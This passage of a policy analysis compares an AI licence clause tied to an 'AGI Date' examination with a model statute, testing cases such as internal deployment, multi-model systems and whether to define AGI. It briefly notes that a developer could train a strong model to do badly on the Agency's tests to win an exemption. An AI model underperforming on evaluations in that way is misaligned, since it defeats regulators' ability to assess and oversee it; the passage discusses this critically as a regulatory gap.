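| An investment firm spends $700 million and 8 × 10^25 operations on a very capable model and uses it only for trading | Can take the model into account | Probably misses it |

The licence ignores compute, so its only weakness with a cheap, strong model is timing. A developer that finishes its system the day after an examination may have to wait a year for the next one. The statute has a bigger gap, because the start-up that built the model falls below both of its thresholds and has no duty to tell anyone about it. The Agency could test the model soon after its release, but other people might already have misused it. A lower threshold for registration alone, perhaps 10^25 operations, would reduce the gap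 and add little burden.

The statute deliberately covers a company whose model is expensive but weak, and relies on the exemption to remove it. But a company with a strong model could train it to do badly on the Agency's tests and get an exemption too. The one-year limit restricts the damage but doesn't prevent it. Under the licence, the developer instead has an incentive to make a weak model look strong by training it on tasks like those in Schedule 2. Sealing the tasks makes this harder, but a developer can often guess what a professional's work involves.

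If the software in Schedule 1 can run only one model, a system assembled from several models fails the examination, even though customers buy it as a single product. If Schedule 1 allows any combination, a developer that wants the AGI Date to arrive could rent a competitor's better model and submit it as one of the parts. Limiting the system to models the developer trained would prevent this, but would also disqualify a product that relied on someone else's speech recognition.

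The 40 models took a total of 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the statute's compute threshold, but paragraph (b) counts each model separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn against assuming that many small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute. In this case, the statute therefore depends on its spending test and the Agency's findings.

Under this licence, the developer gains from an early AGI Date, so it would willingly submit a system it had kept internal. If an early date hurt the developer instead, it could submit a weaker system, and the licensee could object only if it knew the stronger one existed.

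The investment firm falls below both of the statute's thresholds and sells no AI, so the Agency may never hear of the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the underlying problem as circular, because a regulator needs information to show that a company is covered but can often demand it only from companies it already knows are covered. The Agency might learn of the model only through a tip from an employee.

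The model statute does better with internal models at companies it already covers. California and New York require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither state defines the word. A developer can also adjust an internal model every day without making any single change large enough to report. The model statute avoids both problems by requiring reports at a fixed three-month interval, though a report may be almost three months out of date before the next one arrives. The Agency would also have to rely on the company's own account, because the statute gives it no power to inspect. Kwon and Casper found no independent check on such reports in California's or New York's law either.

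### Doing without a definition of AGI

One argument for not defining AGI at all is that parties who know what they want can name it directly, as a date, a payment or a test result. Adding the term "AGI" only gives each side a reason to hire experts on intelligence. The licence clause would work the same without the words "AGI Date", because "AGI" there is only a label for passing the examination. When Microsoft and OpenAI replaced their clause with fixed dates and a payment cap in April 2026, they said the change gave them "greater predictability".

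Schuett makes a similar argument to legislators about the word "AI". He advises them to start from the risk they want to reduce, then describe the techniques, uses or abilities that cause it. He calls the definition of AI in the EU's 2021 draft an "empty shell", because the annexes listing techniques and high-risk uses determined what the draft covered. The model statute follows this advice and never mentions AGI.

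But dates and payment caps protect only the companies that agree to them. Microsoft's licence will run through 2032 even if OpenAI's systems become dangerous in 2028, and the cap on payments between the companies doesn't limit what either owes an injured stranger. A law can avoid the word AGI, but it still has to describe what it covers. Otherwise officials decide case by case, and companies and the public can't predict or check their decisions. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, asserts that the Trump administration already does this, regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria".

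The 2019 clause between OpenAI and Microsoft was also meant to benefit people outside the contract by leaving AGI under a charity's control, but those people had no say when the two companies bargained the clause away.
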